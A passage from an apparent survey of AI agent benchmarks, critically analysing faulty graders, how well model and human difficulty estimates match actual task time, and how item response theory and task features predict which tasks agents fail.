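For Verified, Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by running code. They had Claude loosen the tests flagged as too strict, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from leading agents, and 61% passed. Loosening even a fair test lets more solutions pass, so for comparison they had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of failed solutions passed. The difference supports the flags, but it doesn't show that all the newly accepted solutions were correct. Most of those they inspected from the unflagged group had missed a case related to the reported bug.

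### Other kinds of agent task

Outside issue-fixing, overly lenient tests may be the more common fault. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official graders of six agent benchmarks and counted a fault only after running an example that exposed it. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 33 of the 146 graders examined accepted an agent that was only nearly right, though they rejected one that did nothing. The equivalent for the photo task would be a script that checks whether the file names have changed but not whether the dates are correct. A model that looks only for overly strict tests would miss this fault.

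Accuracy is also harder to measure when there is no fixed list of labels for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used a second model to decide whether each fault reported by its auditing tool, BenchGuard, matched one that human experts had corrected. The second model was instructed to choose "partial" over "unrelated" when in doubt, which could make the tool look more accurate than it is. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, themselves reviewed both the suspected faults and the proposed repairs, and released the repairs they accepted as version 2.1.

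## Do difficulty ratings match the effort people need?

Language models can put tasks in roughly the right order by how long they take people, but they are much worse at estimating the time itself. On software tickets, a model ranked tasks almost as well as the developers who worked on them, but it overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Many difficulty labels in agent datasets are based on the number of actions or subtasks rather than on time.

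### What "hard" can stand for

The most concrete measure of effort is the smallest number of actions that completes a task. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked this out by hand for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Most of the tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer that lists the steps. Two graduate students converted those steps into individual actions, and worked out the steps on their own where the source was missing or unclear. They reviewed each other's results and performed every sequence to confirm that it passed OSWorld's check. The counts come from the shortest sequences the two students found, so shorter ones may exist.

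The students also counted in a second way. They treated actions that a person can perform from the same view of the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column, as one group. The averages per task for six of the nine applications show how much this matters:

| Application | Actions | Groups of actions |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 9.6 | 8.8 |
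| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Spreadsheet tasks need the most actions, but email tasks need the most groups, probably because clicks in an email program often open a new window. A builder who labelled the longest tasks "hard" would pick different tasks depending on which count they used. Both counts also measure the steps taken by someone who already knows how to do the task. GIMP tasks are the shortest by both counts, yet a person who has never edited an image could easily spend ten minutes looking for the right menu.

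Another measure of difficulty is the number of smaller tasks that make up a larger one. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 propose a small desktop task, which an agent carried out and a model checked. GPT-4.1 then proposed a follow-up task, and the cycle repeated. When the agent only partly succeeded, a model rewrote the subtask to describe what the agent had actually done. A model then merged the first *n* subtasks into a single instruction, with *n* from 1 to 6, and *n* became the difficulty level. The average task grows from 5 steps and 1.2 applications at level 1 to 45 steps and 3.3 applications at level 6.

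This method controls task length well. But an agent has already completed every subtask, so a level-6 task is long without containing any one part that was beyond that agent. How the levels relate to human effort is also unclear. Xie and colleagues tested people on 20 tasks, all from level 6. The people completed 70% of them, but there are no results for lower levels to compare this with.

Builders can also simply ask a model for a hard task. As a comparison, Xie and colleagues requested easy, medium and hard tasks of about 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 actions, and kept only those that their agent could complete. It completed 64% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones. A stronger agent, given only the tasks that were kept, completed 60% of the easy tasks and 48% of the hard ones, a much smaller gap. The filter had removed most of the tasks that were actually hard, but the remaining tasks in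 that group were still labelled "hard".

CUA-Gym's difficulty labels may also fail to match the effort people need. Wang and colleagues label each task's difficulty while generating it, and the panel of models that votes on finished tasks also considers whether the difficulty is well calibrated. Neither step involves timing a person. The dataset also excludes tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not solve, so a strong agent has solved even the tasks labelled hard. The share of tasks labelled hard, 45%, is therefore weak evidence of how much work the tasks would be for a person.

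These measures can rank the same tasks in different orders. Here are three invented tasks, with plausible values for each measure:

| Task | Minimum actions | Subtasks | Time for a typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename sixty photos by date | 8 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| Turn off an obscure setting in the photo program | 4 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Create a folder, move a photo into it and make the photo the desktop background | 7 | 3 | 1 minute |

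Each task is the hardest on one measure. The setting task takes the fewest actions but the most time, because nearly all the effort goes into finding the setting. A model that rated it "easy" based on the number of actions would underestimate the effort.

### Sorting programming tasks into time bands

Programming tasks have the most human labels for time, because the developers who reviewed SWE-bench for OpenAI also estimated how long each fix would take. They put 24.5% of the 1,699 tasks under 15 minutes, 53.5% between 15 minutes and an hour, 19.4% between one and four hours, and 2.8% over four hours.

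Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, trained a model to reproduce these labels. They merged the two longest bands, so that easy meant under 15 minutes, medium up to an hour and hard anything longer. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on 80% of the tasks, giving it the issue and the original fix. On the remaining 20%, it chose the right band 75.3% of the time. This test set had only about 340 tasks, so the model's true accuracy is probably between 70% and 80%, well above the 53.5% from always answering "medium". If the model used the three bands about as often as the developers did, its kappa would be roughly 0.59.

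All the model's mistakes were off by one band, so it never confused an easy task with a hard one. But a program that always answered "medium" would never make that mistake either, and the model does seem to favour the middle. When Yang and colleagues ran it on all of SWE-bench, it rated 61% of tasks medium, while the developers gave that rating to 53.5% of the large subset they had labelled.

The classifier's ratings suggest that the tasks in SWE-smith, a training set of 50,137 tasks made by introducing bugs into working code, are noticeably easier than the real ones in SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues scored easy, medium and hard tasks as 1, 5 and 9. On that scale, SWE-bench averages 5.01, and SWE-smith averages about 4.1 when each method of making bugs is weighted by the number of tasks it contributed. They argued that the two datasets are about equally difficult, but the SWE-smith averages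 they cited, 5.27 to 5.72, cover only two of the five methods. The other three average 3.30, 3.60 and 4.88, and the two lowest account for two-thirds of the dataset. This comparison depends on the classifier working as well on artificial bugs as on the real ones it learned from.

For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's labels to predict only whether a task takes more than an hour. The model agreed with the developers on 81% of the 413 held-out tasks. Always answering "under an hour" would have been right 75.8% of the time, because only 100 of the tasks were in the longer group. The model found 71 of those 100 and wrongly labelled about 47 short tasks as long. If a builder used it to collect long tasks, about two in five of the tasks collected would be short.

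Badertdinov and colleagues argue that their labels are better than the common shortcut of counting the files a fix changes. They point out that a change to many files can be trivial, for example if a developer updates the same parameter in each. However, their model and Yang and colleagues' model both saw the original fix, so both may have learned to rely partly on its size. Neither result shows how well a model would rate the difficulty of a task that nobody has solved yet.

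### Estimating minutes from a short description

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 tickets (written requests for software work) from open-source projects. Developers had estimated beforehand how long each ticket would take, then tracked the time they actually spent. The model received only each ticket's title and description, not the solution.

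| Estimate | Spearman correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude with ten timed examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The second column compares only the order of the tickets. The third uses the logarithms of the times, so mistaking 10 minutes for 20 counts as much as mistaking 5 hours for 10.

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. This is true of how they order the tasks by time, which is impressive because the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. The gap is much wider on log times, where the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variation and Claude's explain about 21%, based on the squared correlations.

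Neither Claude's ranking nor the developers' is accurate enough to pick out individual long tasks reliably. If the log times follow a normal distribution, the top fifth of tickets in Claude's ranking would include about 41% of the fifth that actually took longest. The figure would be about 44% for the developers' estimates and 20% for a random choice.

Claude's estimates were also consistent without being accurate. On 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, the researchers varied how they described the imagined worker, for instance as an "employee with appropriate skills" or a competent "human worker". The log estimates from different wordings correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.93. This is far above Claude's correlation of 0.46 with tracked times, though that figure comes from the tickets, not these conversations.

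### Why estimates bunch together

Anthropic found that Claude's estimates were more compressed than the developers' and were too high overall. It overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones.

Some compression follows from imperfect knowledge. Let r be the correlation between the log estimates and the log actual times, and let s_e and s_a be their standard deviations. The average log estimate then rises with the log actual time at a slope of

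b = r × s_e / s_a

If Claude's estimates were as spread out as the actual times, b would equal r, or 0.46. A ticket that took 16 times as long as another would then get an estimate 16^0.46 ≈ 3.6 times as long, on average. For the developers, whose r was 0.67, the estimate would be 6.4 times as long.

Minimising the average error would mean compressing the estimates even more, because when little is known about a ticket, the safest guess is close to the typical time. The spread of estimates that minimises the squared error in log time is s_e = r × s_a, which makes the slope r², or 0.21 for Claude. A ticket that takes 16 times as long as another would then get an estimate only 1.8 times as long. Compressed estimates can therefore be sensible for individual tasks but misleading about the dataset as a whole.

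The tendency to rate long tasks too short matters when someone uses the estimates to describe how varied a dataset is. A builder who defined "hard" as four hours or more would find too few hard tasks, although the model's general overestimation would offset some of the shortage. The tendency also affects comparisons between groups. When Anthropic applied the method to 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated that the average management task would take a person 2.0 hours without AI, and that tasks in food preparation, repair and transport would take 0.3 to 0.5 hours. Anthropic notes that the real differences may be larger. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes random errors, but not this tendency.

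### Do known times help?

Showing the model ten tickets with their actual times made almost no difference in Anthropic's test. The correlation of log times rose by 0.02 and the Spearman correlation fell by 0.05. With 1,000 tickets, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.05, so both changes may be chance. A model can learn a typical time from ten tickets, but little about which details of a new ticket will cause delays.

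Giving models reference times did not prevent compressed estimates either. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long an expert would take on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and security challenges from Cybench. The SWE-bench prompt gave ranges for typical work, from 5–15 minutes for a typo or one-line change to more than four hours for a change to a program's architecture. The models' estimates still spanned too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly. The ranges may have contributed, because the description for 15–60 minutes, "some investigation" and "moderate debugging", would fit most bug reports.

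On Cybench, both models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the time. The correct order is hard to interpret because the prompt included each challenge's official difficulty label, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The overestimates may arise because Liu and colleagues asked how long an experienced person working alone would need, but compared the answers with the times of the first competitors to solve each challenge, who were presumably faster than most. For SWE-bench, the researchers told the models to lean towards higher estimates when uncertain, on the grounds that engineers usually underestimate. So neither test shows clearly how far off the models' own estimates would be.

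Training on many labelled tasks had a clearer effect. Before fine-tuning, the model that Badertdinov and colleagues used for SWE-rebench agreed with the developers on 68% of tasks, less than if it had always chosen the more common label. It rated about 190 of the 413 tasks as taking over an hour, nearly twice as many as the developers did. Fine-tuning cut this to about 118 and raised kappa from roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but the share of long tasks that the model identified fell from 78% to 71%. Most of the improvement came from calling fewer short tasks long, so the model may have mainly learned these developers' threshold for a long task.

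### Estimating from the finished work

A model has more evidence for estimating effort once someone has done the task. METR tested this on sessions from January 2026 in which its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarised what the agent did in each session but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full knowledge of the project would have needed to produce the same result without AI. It had to count only successful work, so abandoned features and bugs the agent introduced added no time to the estimate.

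METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by its staff. Four people judged 26 of their own sessions, and one person judged 8 from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The model's estimates were on average within two to three times the human ones, though a few were further off. The correlation between the logs of the model and human time estimates was 0.83, but with only 34 sessions the true value could be from about 0.68 to 0.91.

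GPT-5's result is well above Claude's 0.46 on tickets, but METR's test was easier in two ways. GPT-5 could read the finished code, while Claude had to predict the work from a title and description. GPT-5 was also compared with estimates from METR's staff, which a model may match more easily than measured times because both may overlook the same delays.

Most of GPT-5's estimates were longer than the staff's. This is consistent with the high correlation, because doubling every estimate would not change the correlation of log times. METR suggests several causes. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It estimated each session separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started again in a new session. The staff were also specialists, probably faster at their own work than the generic engineer in the prompt.

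The overestimates inflate METR's speed-up figures. METR divided the model's estimate by the time people spent, and found that its seven staff members completed these tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster with the agent. If the model's estimates were twice as long as they should be, a person who appeared to be four times as fast would really be only twice as fast. When several staff members judged their own speed-up for particular days, every answer was below the figure calculated from the model's estimates. METR treats its figures as a soft upper bound, which seems right.

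### Estimating from agents' successes and failures

Liu and colleagues developed BRIDGE as an alternative to asking a model for a time. It infers the time from which agents solved a task, without reading the task description at all:

1. Collect records of which agents solved which tasks, across several benchmarks.
2. Fit a model from item response theory, which estimates the ability of the agents and the difficulty of the tasks together. The probability that agent j solves task i is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i))), where θ_j is the agent's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty and a_i is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones.
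3. Take 170 tasks for which METR has human times, and fit a straight line between each task's difficulty b and the logarithm of its time.
4. Use this line to convert the difficulty of any other task into a time.

On METR's tasks, the line explained 81% of the variation in log time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. A task that takes ten times as long would be about 2.8 units harder. Difficulty can also be estimated from incomplete results. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of possible agent-task pairs, and when they removed half of those, the new difficulty estimates still had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

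On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE matched the developers' time bands better than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 did. On Cybench, its estimates were between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of tasks. But Cybench has only 40 tasks, and Liu and colleagues left out any that no agent had solved, which probably removed some of the longest. BRIDGE's estimates also explained only 45% of the variation in the recorded times. If Liu and colleagues calculated that figure on log times, the remaining tasks must have been fairly similar in length. Even a program that gave every task the same typical time would then have been within a factor of two for roughly 80% of them.

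BRIDGE also depends on agents and people finding the same things hard. It would overestimate the time for any task that is quick for a person but difficult for an agent, and *OSWorld 2.0* contains many of these. Faulty tasks cause a similar error, because most agents fail when a hidden test rejects correct solutions, and BRIDGE then assigns the task a long time. Its estimates for SWE-bench Verified tasks run up to 64 hours. Some of the tasks with long estimates may be short ones with unfair tests, since OpenAI's engineers found many faults among the tasks that the company's o3 model often failed.

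A method that models the person directly may suit computer-use tasks better. *TaskSense* (Liu et al., 2025) divides a task into the mental steps that come before each action, gives each step a difficulty score and adds up the scores. The totals correlated strongly with the time people took. In the example of the obscure setting, such a method could count the search for the menu, which a count of clicks leaves out. However, someone has to model the task in detail first.

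### How reliable are the human times?

Most of these comparisons do not use measured times, so a model can do well by matching people's guesses:

| Comparison | Source of the human times | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith and SWE-rebench classifiers | Developers reviewing SWE-bench tasks | No |
| Claude on software tickets | Developers who did the work | Yes |
| METR's judge | Staff, mostly judging their own sessions | No |
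| BRIDGE on SWE-bench Verified | Developers reviewing the tasks | No |
| BRIDGE on Cybench | First competitors to solve each challenge | Yes |

In the ticket data, even developers who knew the code made estimates that had a Spearman correlation of only 0.50 with the time they later recorded. The SWE-bench reviewers were judging other people's projects, so there is little reason to expect that they did better. If they did about as well, a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would still predict actual time only moderately well. A classifier is also marked wrong when it is right and the reviewers are not, so 75.3% could overstate or understate how well Yang and colleagues' model judges effort.

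Tracked time can also be unreliable, because a developer who estimates two hours may stretch the work to fill them or round the recorded time to match. If this happened often, it would make the developers' estimates look more accurate than they were, but it would not help Claude's estimates in the same way.

The answer also depends on whose effort is being estimated. The times for METR's 170 benchmark tasks are for someone who knows the field but not the particular task, whereas METR told its judge to assume an engineer with full knowledge of the project. Liu and colleagues' prompt for SWE-bench described someone moderately familiar with the code. An engineer who has to learn a project first could easily take several times as long as one who maintains it, a difference as large as the errors METR found in its judge.

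The effort a task needs also depends on the standard required. Liu and colleagues applied BRIDGE to machine-learning competitions and estimated separate times for submitting a valid entry and for winning a medal. The estimates ranged from under a minute to several hours for valid entries, and from 4 to 64 hours for most medals. A label that gives a single time for a competition would be wrong for at least one of these goals.

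The comparisons with human times covered only programming and security work. The time a desktop task takes may depend more on what the person knows, because not knowing a single feature can account for most of it. Someone who knows the batch-rename function might rename the sixty photos in 2 minutes, while renaming them by hand at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes.

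## Do difficulty ratings predict which tasks agents fail?

A language model's ratings help predict which programming tasks agents will fail when a statistical model fitted to past results sets the weight of each rating. The predictions separate easy groups of tasks from hard ones, but they are often wrong about individual tasks and are less accurate on benchmarks that no agent has tried.

### Separating hard tasks from weak agents

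A low success rate can mean that a task is hard or that only weak agents tried it. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams and which BRIDGE uses to estimate human times, separates the two. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty β:

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

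Suppose an older agent has an ability of 0 and a newer one an ability of 2. For three invented tasks, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Task | Difficulty | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename sixty photos by date | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| Find the cause of a wrong total in a spreadsheet | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Rebuild a damaged photo catalogue | 3 | 5% | 27% |

To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties under which the agents' recorded successes and failures are most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so researchers have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero. The one-parameter model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent, so no agent could be better at rebuilding the catalogue, the harder task, than at renaming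 the photos.

Collecting the record is expensive. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). A newly drafted task has no record, so a model that could estimate β by reading the task would be useful.

### From 15 ratings to a prediction

Ge and colleagues tested this on four programming benchmarks. Besides SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, they used Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which an agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. Their method works as follows:

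1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the task, its tests and its reference solution, then rates the task on 12 scales. "Solution hint", for instance, runs from 0 for no hint to 3 for an exact solution. "Debugging complexity" runs from 1 for an obvious cause to 5 for a deep investigation.
2. GPT-5.4 explores the project's files and rates three more features: the size of the codebase, how concentrated the fix is likely to be, and the complexity of the programming languages.
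3. A regression learns weights w and a constant c that turn the 15 ratings f into the difficulties from IRT. It minimises Σ(β − w·f − c)² + λ‖w‖², where the last term penalises large weights so that the regression does not fit quirks of the training tasks.
4. For a new task, the predicted difficulty is β̂ = w·f + c. An agent whose ability is known from other tasks then has a predicted chance of success of σ(θ − β̂).

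Claude rates features of each task, such as a 4 for debugging complexity, and a regression fitted to past results converts those ratings into a prediction of how many agents will fail. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model's bare label of "hard", the kind most datasets have, would predict failure.

Ge and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning: if one picks a successful attempt and a failed attempt at random, AUC is the chance that the successful one had the higher predicted probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for tasks that the regression had not seen:

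| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (each agent's average success rate) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| 15 ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Upper bound (IRT fitted to all results) | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The upper bound comes from an IRT model that had access to the results the other methods had to predict. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratings cover 54% of the distance from the baseline to this bound. On the other three benchmarks, they cover 30% to 33%.

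The scores may be slightly inflated, because Ge and colleagues chose the 15 features by hand for their usefulness on these same benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt also included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which may account for part of that result. Changing the model that rated the tasks made little difference on SWE-bench but a large one on GSO. In a version that combined the ratings with embeddings, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 lowered the GSO score from 0.804 to 0.701, which is below the baseline.

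### Why AUC rewards knowing which agents are strong

The baseline treats all tasks in a benchmark as equally difficult, yet it scores well above 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. Suppose agent a succeeded at task t, and agent a′ failed at task t′. The prediction ranks these attempts correctly if the gap between ability and predicted difficulty is larger for the successful one:

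AUC = P(θ_a − β̂_t > θ_a′ − β̂_t′)

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the two β̂ terms cancel:

AUC = P(θ_a > θ_a′)

The AUC then depends only on how often the agent that succeeded is stronger than the agent that failed. It usually is, because strong agents account for most successes and weak agents for most failures. If one agent solves 80% of tasks and another solves 20%, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the predictor contains no information about any task.

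Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in real data from 17 benchmarks. Using one constant difficulty for all tasks gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Using the difficulties from the fitted IRT model gave an AUC of 0.937.

This argument changes how to read Ge and colleagues' results but doesn't overturn them. Their baseline already accounts for each agent's strength, so the rise from 0.718 to 0.840 on SWE-bench Verified comes from information about the tasks. The 0.840 is misleading only when compared with the 0.5 of random guessing, because nearly two-thirds of the difference between them comes from knowing the agents.

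Other agents' results on a task seem to predict a new agent's result better than reading the task does. Ge and colleagues also predicted results for new agents that combined a familiar model with a familiar scaffold (the software around the model). Using only the share of earlier agents that had solved each task gave an AUC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding estimates of the new agents' abilities raised it to 0.930. The comparison is rough because the attempts differ from those in the other experiment, but a builder who can do a few trial runs should probably prefer their results to ratings.

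### What the tests and the solution add

A model that reads only the problem statement has much less to go on. Ge and colleagues repeated the ratings with increasing amounts of information and let the regression use the 15 most useful features each time:

| Information | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
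| Plus project files | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Plus tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Plus solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

On GSO, ratings from the problem statement alone do no better than the baseline of 0.718. The statement identifies the function to speed up, but the difficulty depends on how the expert sped it up, which only the solution shows. On Terminal-Bench, adding material beyond the problem statement barely improves the ratings. The instructions may already describe most of the work, or the benchmark's own difficulty label may have helped.

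In the table, the solution brings the largest gain only on GSO, although Ge and colleagues write that it does so on three of the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the tests brings three times the gain of then adding the solution. This makes sense for bug fixes, because their hidden tests can require things that the issue never mentions.

Benchmark builders usually have tests and a solution for every task, so they can use the full method. Someone rating requests from real users has only the instruction, so the first row of the table is a better guide to the results they can expect.

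### Benchmarks that no agent has tried

Ratings would save the most money on a new benchmark, before anyone has run an agent on it. Ge and colleagues simulated that case by training on three benchmarks and predicting results on a fourth. The ratings scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with a baseline of 0.571, and 0.743 on GSO, compared with a baseline of 0.637.

These gains were measured against a weaker baseline than the similar-sized gains on familiar benchmarks. It used each model's success rate on the other benchmarks, which is a poor measure of strength because different models had attempted different benchmarks. The earlier baseline, which used success rates from the target benchmark itself, scored 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. The part of the gain that comes from recognising hard tasks could therefore be as small as 0.04 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.03 on GSO, and the rest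 would come from better estimates of the agents' abilities. Ge and colleagues call the predicted difficulties in this setting a coarse first estimate.

Krsteski and Meyer avoided the problem by leaving the agents out of the score. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, which included web navigation, mathematics and office work as well as programming. They then measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty. They first standardised the difficulties within each benchmark, so predicting only which benchmarks are hard does not improve a method's score.

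Their features are also different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task, and smaller models then read that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the researchers calculated the entropy of the smaller model's prediction for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. High entropy means the text is hard to predict, which may happen more often when the reasoning is about an unfamiliar or complicated task.

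| Features | Known benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined features include entropy from five models, the disagreements between them, embeddings and facts about the benchmark. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.399 means that the fifth of tasks predicted to be hardest would contain about 39% of the tasks that are actually in the hardest fifth. At 0.225, it would contain 30%, and a random fifth would contain 20%. On unseen benchmarks, the average correlation rose to 0.295 with a slightly different regression, but the standard deviation between benchmarks was 0.230, so the method must have been close to useless on some of them.

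This weak result does not establish that ratings are equally weak. Krsteski and Meyer did not ask a model to rate anything, and their features come from descriptions of the task and its environment, without the tests or the solution. Ge and colleagues did ask for ratings, but only for programming tasks, and they reported AUC but no rank correlations. Neither study shows how well direct ratings would rank web or desktop tasks.

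Human completion time is an imperfect substitute. It had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.42 with fitted difficulty across the 1,676 tasks for which Krsteski and Meyer had human times.

### Using wrong predictions to find faulty tasks

A task can be much harder for agents than its description suggests because its tests are unfair. It can also be much easier, perhaps because models saw the solution in training. Krsteski and Meyer propose looking for both cases by subtracting the predicted difficulty from the observed one, with both on the standardised scale:

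residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

Two tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified served as a test, and both residuals had the expected sign. One task lacked information that an agent needed, and agents solved it in only 9% of attempts. Its residual was 1.46 − 0.05 = 1.41. The other was an example of contamination. Agents solved it in 72% of attempts, and its residual was −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56.

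However, the predictor contributed nothing to this success. It gave both tasks the same difficulty, 0.05, so the residuals show only that agents found one task harder than average and the other easier. For a least-squares prediction, the residual's correlation with observed difficulty is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and observed difficulty. Here r is about 0.4, which gives about 0.92, so a list of the tasks with the largest residuals would be almost the same as a list of the tasks that agents fail most. The method could become useful with a much better predictor, but it would still need agents' results, so it cannot replace checking the tests before anyone runs an agent.

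### Counting features instead of rating them

A program can count some of the properties that Claude rated, such as the scope of a change. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used 54 such counts to predict results on 45,769 tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B with the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted each task about five times on average. It succeeded on every attempt for 49.8% of the tasks and failed on every attempt for 32.5%.

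The paper's best classifier predicted whether the agent would solve a task at least once with an AUC of 0.863. There was only one agent, so the classifier could not benefit from differences in ability between agents, and giving every task the same prediction would have scored 0.5. The most important predictors were the number of lines deleted in the reference solution, the number of separate edits and the distance between those edits. Failure was more likely when any of these was higher.

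The figure probably still overstates how well the method would work on new projects, because Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so the same projects appear in both the training and test sets. Counts that describe only the project, such as its number of files, scored 0.839 alone, although they can hardly distinguish two tasks from the same project. Much of the AUC may therefore reflect which projects, or which of the two datasets, the agent did well on. Similarly, benchmark averages scored 0.806 for Krsteski and Meyer.

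Counts of grammatical features in the issue text, such as pronouns per sentence, did much worse, with an AUC of 0.599. These counts don't capture the text's meaning. Ge and colleagues' ratings from the problem statement alone beat their baseline on three of four benchmarks, so the text contains useful information for a model that understands it.

Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) test counted features more strictly in *DARE*. They define difficulty as the share of agents that failed a task, and predict it from 151 features of the issue, project, solution and tests. They divided 2,594 tasks into four groups, trained a model on three and predicted difficulty in the fourth. The Spearman correlations between predicted and actual difficulty ranged from 0.476 to 0.621.

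| Prediction | Spearman correlation | Share of the hardest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Krsteski and Meyer, unseen benchmark | 0.225 | 30% |
| Krsteski and Meyer, known benchmarks | 0.399 | 39% |
| Lee and colleagues, SWE-bench-Live | 0.476 | 43% |
| Lee and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 0.621 | 52% |

The last column again assumes normally distributed difficulties. Three of Lee and colleagues' four groups come from the original SWE-bench and its 12 projects, so the result for SWE-bench-Live, a collection of newer issues, is the closest to a test on an unseen benchmark. It is the lowest of the four results, but still about twice Krsteski and Meyer's average for unseen benchmarks. The difference is plausible because Python bug fixes resemble each other more than web navigation resembles mathematics, and because DARE uses the solution.

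DARE also identifies which group of features, such as the size of the change or the search for the right file, adds most to a task's predicted difficulty, and gives the agent a matching tool. On nine hard tasks, with 25 runs per task in each condition, these tools raised the success rate from 54.7% to 79.6%. Lee and colleagues compared the matched tools only with no tool. A poorly matched tool might have helped as much, so the experiment doesn't establish that DARE correctly identified why the tasks were hard.

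### Why difficulty shifts as models improve

In the example with the photo tasks, finding the cause of the wrong total is hard for the older agent, which fails 73% of the time, and fairly easy for the newer one, which succeeds 73% of the time. The task's β is 1 for both agents, and only their ability differs. A label of "hard" based on a failure rate therefore becomes outdated as agents improve, though the order of the tasks can stay the same.

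Lee and colleagues found this pattern in SWE-bench Verified. They split 125 agents into earlier and later halves by submission date and calculated each task's failure rate in each half. The later agents failed less often, but the tasks' failure rates in the two halves had a Spearman correlation of 0.921. Between agents built on OpenAI's models and agents built on Anthropic's, the correlation was 0.808. It may be lower partly because these groups had only 12 and 9 agents, which makes their failure rates imprecise, and partly because some tasks suit one company's models better than the other's.

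In the same study, DARE sets the scale of its predicted failure rates for each benchmark using the results of two agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the best ranking of the four groups but the largest average error, 25 percentage points. Most of the errors are overestimates. Among tasks that DARE expected 40% to 60% of agents to fail, the median failure rate was 23.8%. This is probably because many of the other agents were stronger than these two, since the best success rate on the benchmark rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026.

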